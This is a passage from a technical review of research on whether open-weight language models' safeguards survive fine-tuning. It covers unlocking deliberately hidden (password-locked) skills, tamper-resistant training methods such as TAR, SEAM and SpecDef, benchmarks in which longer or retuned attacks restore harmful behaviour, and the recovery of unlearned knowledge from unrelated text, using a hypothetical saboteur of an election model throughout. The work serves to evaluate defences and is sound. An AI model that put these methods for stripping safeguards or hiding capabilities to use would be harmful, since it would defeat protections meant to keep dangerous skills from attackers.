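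Even then, good answers to easy questions may be enough to unlock the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a model on some mathematics problems spread to problems of other difficulty levels, as well as other subjects. By analogy, a saboteur might train the model on competent analyses of simple cases that other people have written. For example, the Bipartisan Policy Center's public table of election threats, though written for defenders, is a set of short worked examples.

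An attacker with no good answers to train on can try reinforcement learning if he can tell good answers from bad. In one method Greenblatt and colleagues used, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. After these 32,000 attempts, the model had regained most of its hidden skill at writing programs and explaining mistakes in them, without any demonstrations. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and so rarely answered correctly that there was little to reward. Giving the model a few mediocre demonstrations first often made the process faster.

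A developer could exploit this weakness by having the locked model produce gibberish, which would give reinforcement learning no good answers to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues tried something similar with random text, and reinforcement learning failed to unlock the model. But training on good demonstrations still unlocked it almost as easily as before.

Scoring is a bigger obstacle for adversarial reasoning. A computer can test a program automatically, but it can't test whether a plan would disrupt an election. Reading 32,000 plans at five minutes each would take the saboteur about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, and he might not recognise the best ones. He could have another model score the plans instead. When Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of each program as the reward, training went faster at first, but the programs eventually got worse because those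 with the highest scores weren't always correct. Much better judges are available now, though a plan's chances of success are harder to judge than whether a program works.

The experiments may also make unlocking look easier than it sometimes is. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into their models for the experiments, so it may have been unusually easy to bring out. They think their results are more informative about skills that someone has deliberately hidden, such as those of an election model locked with a code word, than about skills that happen to be hard to bring out.

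## Does training a model to resist tampering hold up?

Refusal training shapes how a model behaves when it is released, but doesn't protect it against later training by someone else. Tamper-resistant training is meant to add that protection, and it can hold off the attacks the developer anticipated. Researchers who attack the finished models in other ways, or just for longer, usually get the harmful behaviour back, often within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update to the weights, computed from a small batch of examples). The few defences that do better have mostly also made the model worse at ordinary work. The experiments use general harmful requests, or exam questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, as stand-ins for adversarial reasoning.

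### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of the best-known methods, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The paper assumed an attacker who can change the weights in any way but has only enough computing power for about 500 training steps.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as trained refusals or the unlearning of a subject, and then repeats this procedure:

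1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the altered copy.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would make the safeguard work better there, and apply that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, correct the original model so that it keeps its ordinary abilities.

As a shortcut in the third step, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, and assume that a change that helps the altered copy will also help the original. An exact calculation would trace the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model.

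The whole procedure minimises a combined loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_a)\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\theta_a$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over such attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works on harmful data. The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, combines the model's prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changes in its internal activations. The two $\lambda$s weight these losses, and for biology the ratio was 4 to 1 in favour of tamper resistance.

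The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues tried reversing the sign of the attacker's own loss, which trains the attacked copy to predict harmful text badly. The attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps but then fell again, so the attacker could succeed by continuing to train. They had more success training the copy to be uncertain, with its probabilities spread evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually stopped the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

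TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing would score 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method without special protection against tampering.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
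| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The post-attack results are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, so the protection lasted well beyond the 64 steps the developers simulated in training. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points.

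TAR protected refusals much less. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time (61.7% in the paper's text), versus 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable when attacks used adapters or some learning rates (which set the size of each training step) that the rehearsals hadn't covered. They thought future work could easily fix this.

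### Making harmful training backfire

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, which is designed to prevent that combination. If the attacker trains the model hard enough to make it harmful, it should lose its general ability.

It works through gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker training on harmful examples with learning rate $\eta$ shifts the weights by $-\eta g_a$, and for a small step this changes the loss on ordinary examples by roughly

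$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}\approx-\eta\; g_a\cdot g_b.$$

Harmful training also improves ordinary performance if the gradients point in similar directions, making $g_a\cdot g_b$ positive. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and every step towards harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse. SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients by minimising their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

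The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$ is the cosine similarity. The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it usable. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, general performance fell nearly to guessing; without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, harmful training no longer damaged it.

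Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's general ability score by less than one point. In the most demanding test, Wang and colleagues built the defence with seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with others. Their attacks ran for 250 steps by default.

| Learning rate | No defence: harmfulness | No defence: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
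| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

In their main series of attacks, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. None of those attacks met that standard, but the gentlest attack in this table narrowly did. This suggests that an attacker might do better by training slowly than by training hard.

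Wang and colleagues also report that a ruined model is extremely hard to restore. This matters little to an attacker who has kept the original file, because he can start again from it. Self-destruction deters him only if all his attempts fail, including those designed to preserve the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks of that kind and recommend that others develop better ones.

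SEAM might be hard to apply to the election model. The harmful examples would be plans for disrupting a vote, and the ordinary ones would presumably include election offices' own threat assessments, which contain much of the same analysis. An example's gradient can't oppose itself, so the more the two sets overlap, the harder the trap is to build. If the developer left the threat assessments out of the ordinary set, a county that fine-tuned its downloaded copy on them might set off the trap.

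### Four assumptions about the attacker

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning, 12 of them published since 2025. Some, like TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, which the survey calls anchoring. Others, like SEAM, rely on self-destruction. All 15 reduce to four templates for the loss, each with its own assumption about what the attacker will do.

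| Template | Loss | Assumption about the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | He changes the model only within the limits $\Delta$ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | He needs the internal features that the developer scrambled | RepNoise |
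| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | His attack resembles the short one that the developer simulated | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | Harmful training keeps damaging general ability, however long he trains | SEAM, SDD |

Every template includes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, the usual loss for training a model to be safe and useful. $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on tasks that measure general ability.

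A robust-basin defence looks for the worst disturbance $\delta$ to the model's weights or activations within the limits $\Delta$, and trains the model to stay safe under it. Information removal adds a term, $R_{\text{purge}}$, that pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. In a look-ahead defence, $\theta'$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $R$ penalises whatever the developer doesn't want in the attacked model. In TAR, this is the loss of the safeguard. CTRAP uses the same template for self-destruction, training the attacked model to answer ordinary text with a fixed error message. A coupling trap directly trains a link between harmful progress and general damage, without simulating an attack. SDD does this by teaching the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text.

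All four assumptions describe the model at release or shortly afterwards. A developer could simulate longer attacks during training, but that takes much more compute. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated 64-step attacks 750 times for WMDP, which is 48,000 steps without any shortcuts. Attacks ten times as long would take 480,000. The attacker can decide to train for a few hundred more steps after seeing the finished model.

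### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether simply continuing an attack is enough to defeat the defences. They applied six of them (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then trained an adapter for each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, for three passes (3,375 steps). They did this at three learning rates, making 72 attacks on defended models, and attacked the undefended versions in the same way.

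At 21 points during each attack, they measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge model that rates how useful an answer is for a harmful request, from 0 to 1. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

Harmfulness rose in every run, but a rise of 0.022 would hardly help anyone, so the comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data. They didn't delay the attacker much either, since harmfulness usually rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

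The attacker did not always have to give up general ability. At the highest learning rate, the attack raised the harmfulness of Llama 2 with the Vaccine defence from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537. On Zephyr, CTRAP did not stop the attack, and harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The defence did make the attack reduce general ability, but only from 0.574 to 0.501, far short of collapse.

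VAA did better. It gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model is most likely to forget during harmful fine-tuning. On Zephyr, the defended model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But even before the attack, that model scored only 0.425 for general ability, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and the strongest attack reduced its score to 0.378. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, by which time general ability had dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. An attacker would have little use for that model, but could stop fine-tuning earlier and keep a more useful one.

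The study used one random seed, one set of harmful examples and one type of attack, so another attacker might do better or worse against a particular defence. VAA on Zephyr might also fail under an attack longer than three passes. Zloczower and colleagues built the defended models themselves and had to adapt SAM-unlearning from biology to harmful requests. They did not test TAR, SEAM or any information-removal defence.

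### Changing the attacker's settings

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already re-examined TAR and RepNoise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, they found that small changes to the attacks could overturn the original conclusions. Repeating an attack with different random seeds could be enough, as could changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data. Attackers routinely make such changes, often unintentionally, so a developer who tests with one fixed setup may get a result that others can't reproduce.

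*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such tests harder to pass by luck. The version presented at the KDD conference in August 2026 ran nine types of attack on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth.

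Without this limit on lost ability, the search can pick models that agree to every request but are too impaired to be useful. In one such case, Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

**All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74** on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak phrase to the training examples.

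Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B published by the defences' inventors, so poor reimplementation can't explain their results. Of the five, TAR reduced the worst-case result the most, by 0.12. But even before any attack, its model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The search measured each model's loss of ability from its own starting point, so an attack on the TAR model could count as a success even if it left the model far less capable than ordinary Llama. An attacker would do better to download a different model with the same skill, if one is available.

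Hossain and colleagues also built 21 defended models by applying seven defences to each of three base models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to less than 0.10, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The few larger models tested, none of which had a special defence, were no more resistant to tampering than smaller ones. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 on the benchmark, which measures compliance with harmful requests, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. These results apply to safeguards that make a model refuse, and don't show how well defences that rely on the model lacking knowledge perform.

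Some defences also fail without any fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found this for SEAM in most of their tests and for TAR to a lesser extent.

### Hundreds of steps or thousands

Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing defences against tampering often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps. They add that longer-lasting methods tend to seriously damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

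One figure counts training examples and the other counts training steps. At eight examples per step, the batch size Zloczower and colleagues used, 4,000 examples would be 500 steps, which is about what the outside researchers found. A claim of 40,000 examples would mean 5,000 steps, about ten times what they found. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they repeat the comparison, which may exaggerate the gap.

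Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured tamper resistance more directly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B on biology until each scored above 60% on the biology part of WMDP, and repeated this at several learning rates.

| Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 steps | Not within 510 steps | Not within 510 steps |
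| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

TAR withstands more than 500 steps at the lowest learning rate but only 66 at a higher one, so testing only the lowest rate would overstate its resistance. At the two highest rates, TAR still withstands three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, so the training does add some resistance. RepNoise, whose lead author was also Rosati, added very little at most settings.

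A multiple of a small number is still small, however. At eight examples per step, 66 steps would use at most 528 examples. If TAR made a saboteur collect 500 worked examples of election disruption where he would otherwise need 100, that might cost him a week of writing at five minutes each. (The examples in Rosati and colleagues' experiments came from a ready-made dataset, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply to elections.)

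### Slowing the attacker by design

Rosati and colleagues also asked how far a developer could slow fine-tuning in principle. They describe tamper resistance as controlling the convergence rate, the speed at which training brings the loss down to a given level. That speed depends on the curvature of the loss, or how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to take smaller ones.

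For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the standard guarantee for the fastest method based on gradients alone requires

$$k\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss. $L$ measures the curvature, and $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100. Real language models don't have bowl-shaped losses, but high curvature limits the step size for them as well.

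A developer can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. In the earlier two-weight example, two settings gave the same output but responded differently to training. Rosati and colleagues' method, *SpecDef* (spectral deformation), does something similar to a whole layer. It multiplies the largest factors by which the layer stretches its inputs, then adds another layer that shrinks the results back.

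Adjusting the learning rate was enough with two weights, but it doesn't solve the problem with billions. An attacker usually sets one rate for all of them, and a rate low enough for the stretched layers barely changes the rest. Many language models stop learning at rates below about one in a million.

The treatment takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and it hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. When Rosati and colleagues stretched five layers of Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 10,000, attempts to teach it biology broke the model within about 13 steps at every learning rate they tried. They count a broken model as a successful defence. Three more sophisticated training methods, which account for curvature, also failed once the stretching was strong enough.

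The same paper proves that this protection has a limit. An attacker who knows what the developer did can spread the stretching over additional layers. Adding at most $k-1$ new layers for each existing one reduces the largest stretch from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. When $k$ is 4, a factor of 10,000 becomes 10, and the model becomes up to four times as large. The trillion-weight election model imagined earlier would then need 100 chips instead of 25, at $300 an hour instead of $75. To make the attacker double $k$ to reach the same remaining stretch, the developer would have to square $M$.

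The attacker may not need to go that far against SpecDef, because its designers acknowledge that an attacker could cancel it by combining the added layers with the stretched ones. The theorem matters more for stronger versions whose changes might be hidden. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and an attacker can undo any such change. Rosati and colleagues conclude that defences that only slow training can't stop an attacker with enough knowledge and computing power, and that a secure defence would have to work differently.

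### Protection against accidents

Slowing training can still help when people aren't trying to remove the safeguards. Rosati and colleagues call this the "safety regime" and separate it from the "security regime", in which a motivated attacker adapts to the defence. A county that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own election manuals would be in the safety regime, because it has no reason to search for the most harmful learning rate or to add layers.

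Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this with a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They also searched for the defence's best settings, which its inventors may not have found. Booster, a look-ahead defence that penalises progress on harmful examples after one simulated step, reduced the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced the harmfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22.

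Under the full-strength attack, all of these models went back to at least 0.82. A developer could reasonably use such a defence to keep careless customers from damaging a model's refusals, if the loss of general ability is acceptable, but it would be a mistake to rely on it when releasing a model that has a dangerous skill.

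## Does unlearning remove a skill or hide it?

Tamper-resistant training usually protects a model that still has the dangerous skill, while unlearning tries to remove the skill so that an attacker can't recover it. The quick unlearning methods mostly hide the skill, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning bring it back, in some cases on unrelated text. A much slower method, which trains a new network on the old one's answers, comes closer to removing the skill, but it can take nearly as much compute as training the model again. Researchers have tested these methods on biology, computer security, historical dates, arithmetic and Korean, but not on adversarial reasoning outside computer security.

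### What to lose and what to keep

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something collects two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. For the election model, the forget set might be plans for disrupting a vote, and the retain set might be encyclopedia articles and election manuals. Neither has to come from the model's original training data.

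The two sets pull in different directions, so a method has to balance them. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, write the general objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x),\,p_{\theta}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_F$ rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the text in the forget set. The second term uses the KL divergence to compare the predictions of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the new model, $\theta$, on the retain set $D_R$. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses $\gamma$. If it is too small, unlearning damages the rest of the model, and if it is too large, the model forgets very little.

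Some methods work on the model's outputs. Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, making the model worse at predicting that text, while training it normally on the retain set. It has no natural stopping point. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to make a small bilingual model forget Korean, and the model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to as much as 35. Maximum-entropy unlearning does have a natural stopping point, because it aims for an even spread of probabilities over the next token, as TAR does. Under this method, the loss on Korean levelled off at about 12.4, and the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

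RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and trains some of the layers on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_R}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

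where $h(t)$ is the activations for token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is what they were in the original model, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first part pushes the activations for any forbidden text towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps them where they were for everything else. The later layers then receive noise when someone asks about virology, and the model answers as if it were guessing. But they may still be able to use the right activations if those ever arrive again.

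### Testing with facts the attacker doesn't have

After unlearning, a model's score on four-option multiple-choice questions about the forbidden subject typically falls close to the 25% expected from guessing. This drop doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or still has them but doesn't use them.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a strict definition of removal. If unlearning removes the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those the developer would have ended up with if the founding year had been 1949 and the model had been trained on that date instead. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero, written $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, so nobody could work out the answer from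 the weights.

Deeb and Roger estimated this using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. The developer makes the model unlearn all of them. The attacker then fine-tunes it on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tests it on the remaining 157. If the held-out answers come back, the model must have had them all along. To check that training on some facts doesn't teach the others, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right after training on the rest.

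The study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned were dates, general exam questions, and WMDP weapons questions with overlapping items removed. The attack retrained the model on some of these facts and tested it on the rest. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on those held-out facts, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. **It was at least 88% for every set of facts the model had learned in pretraining.** On the dates, the attack still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%.

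Two of the three unlearning methods worked better when Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning. Those two methods had recovery rates below 35%, while RMU still failed. Guessing alone would give around 25% if the original model knew nearly every birthday, so the model had regained few of them. A developer who tests unlearning on facts planted for the purpose may therefore get a much better result than on a skill learned in pretraining.

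A good result on this test doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so training on some facts might not uncover the others. They tried a milder version of this, teaching the birthdays to the first half of the layers and using the second half to hide selected ones. This lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, but the attack quickly returned it to 83%.

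The test also doesn't work for most skills, because practice on some examples improves performance on others. Deeb and Roger give programming as their example, and finding the weak points of an election is surely another, since worked analyses of four counties would help anyone analyze a fifth. Testing whether unlearning removed such a skill requires comparing the unlearned model with one that never had it.

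### Recovery without the forbidden subject

Attackers can often restore an unlearned skill without using any of the forgotten facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Another attack cancelled certain directions in the model's activations without changing its weights. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Because this attack involved no training, the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

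McKinney and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with a more refined method. Theirs changes the weights in a few large steps,

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,G^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_F$ is the direction that makes the model forget fastest. The matrix $G$, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, estimates how much each change to the weights would disturb the model's predictions on the retain set, and dividing by it steers the step away from disruptive changes. As an invented example, suppose that raising either of two weights does equal damage to the model's virology, but that the first disturbs ordinary text 100 times as much by this measure. The method then moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first.

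They applied eight such steps to Zephyr 7B, an open model, and compared the result with versions treated with either RMU or ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless but coherent answers on forbidden subjects.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Change in ordinary answers (KL, hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
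| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 5.3 |
| Gauss-Newton | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 2.9 |

By these figures, all three methods work well. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,600 passages (200 steps of eight), using ordinary Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the forget set. Nearly all of the biology score returned. Wikipedia text alone restored the ELM and RMU models to their original scores. It had the least effect on the Gauss-Newton model, but training on related documents reversed that model's unlearning too, and its designers say that it isn't an effective defence if attackers have the weights.

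An attacker can download Wikipedia for free, and 200 training steps would cost a few dollars at most, based on Casper and colleagues' estimate of computing costs.

Researchers disagree about why unrelated text has this effect. Earlier work pointed to overlap in subject matter, as when text about a novel's characters revives forgotten passages from the novel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect more to syntax. Training an unlearned model on sentences structured like the forgotten ones changes its weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten sentences themselves. If that is right, removing every mention of elections from an attacker's training data wouldn't necessarily keep the election skill hidden.

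Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the model's activations instead. These can vary in thousands of directions, but a few dominant ones account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly shifts the activations along those few, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that shift. In their simplified analysis, the share of the shift that an attacker reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is about

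$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction varies 100 times as much as another, the attacker will have undone only 3% of the shift along the minor direction by the time he has undone 95% along the dominant one.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that unlearns along the minor directions, and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's held-out facts. On computer security, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and the attack raised it to 54.6%, reversing 90% of the drop. The best combination that included the new method lowered the score to 25.9%, and the attack raised it only to 31.6%, reversing 18% of the drop. The model's general knowledge score fell by less than half a point.

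That is far better than the earlier quick methods managed, and it could mean that removal doesn't need much compute. But the formula also implies that an attacker who keeps training will eventually reverse the minor shifts as well. Xiao and colleagues answer that the training signal along those directions averages out across examples, so the attacker could never reliably reverse them. Testing this would require other researchers to attack the method with different data and settings, as they did with the tamper-resistant defences.

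### Unlearning again after an attack

McKinney and colleagues do have a remedy for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The company saves the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, then adds it to the weights that come out of the customer's training:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

Adding the correction lowered the biology score again, even in models that had trained directly on part of the forget set, and it worked better with the Gauss-Newton update than with the others. It takes almost no compute because it needs no further training. If a county fine-tuned a hosted election model on its own manuals, the host could add the correction afterward to suppress the disruption skill again, but a thief has no reason to add it to his copy.

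### Teaching a new network

Lee and colleagues showed that unlearned models can relearn a skill quickly even when they behave almost exactly like a model that never learned it. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

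Next, they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third network, which started with random weights and learned from the same predictions, was about as slow as the oracle. Rosati and colleagues proved that two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds, and this experiment is a practical example.

A developer with a suitable oracle could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute, and found that an ordinary unlearned model will do:

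1. Suppress the skill in the existing model with a quick method. This model is the teacher.
2. Create a student, a network of the same design with random weights.
3. Run unsorted pretraining text through both, and train the student to give the same probabilities for the next token as the teacher.

Training a student on a teacher's outputs in this way is called distillation. The unsorted text still includes Korean, but the student trains on the teacher's predictions instead of the actual next word. After maximum-entropy unlearning, those predictions are spread almost evenly over every token when the text is Korean. The teacher's knowledge of Korean remains in its weights but has almost no effect on these predictions, so the student gets no signal that would lead it to develop the same knowledge. The bilingual model in the earlier experiment already had that knowledge and could match the oracle's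 outputs without removing it.

This explanation assumes that the teacher's outputs reveal none of the forbidden skill. In a parallel arithmetic experiment, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The best maximum-entropy teacher solved 80% of the permitted problems and 1.3% of the forbidden ones. The RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning. Adversarial reasoning might be a harder case, because a teacher that refuses to plan an attack on a polling place could still reveal some of the skill when it discusses queues or staffing.

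Lee and colleagues measured relearning every five steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result for the attacker at each point. The attack on the language models used about 8 million tokens of Korean. Models that had only been through unlearning regained the skill rapidly. The students relearned it much more slowly, some at nearly the same pace as a model trained from the start on filtered data, which is the usual standard for real removal.

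### Damaging the old network instead

The student in these experiments needed as many updates as the original model did in pretraining. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

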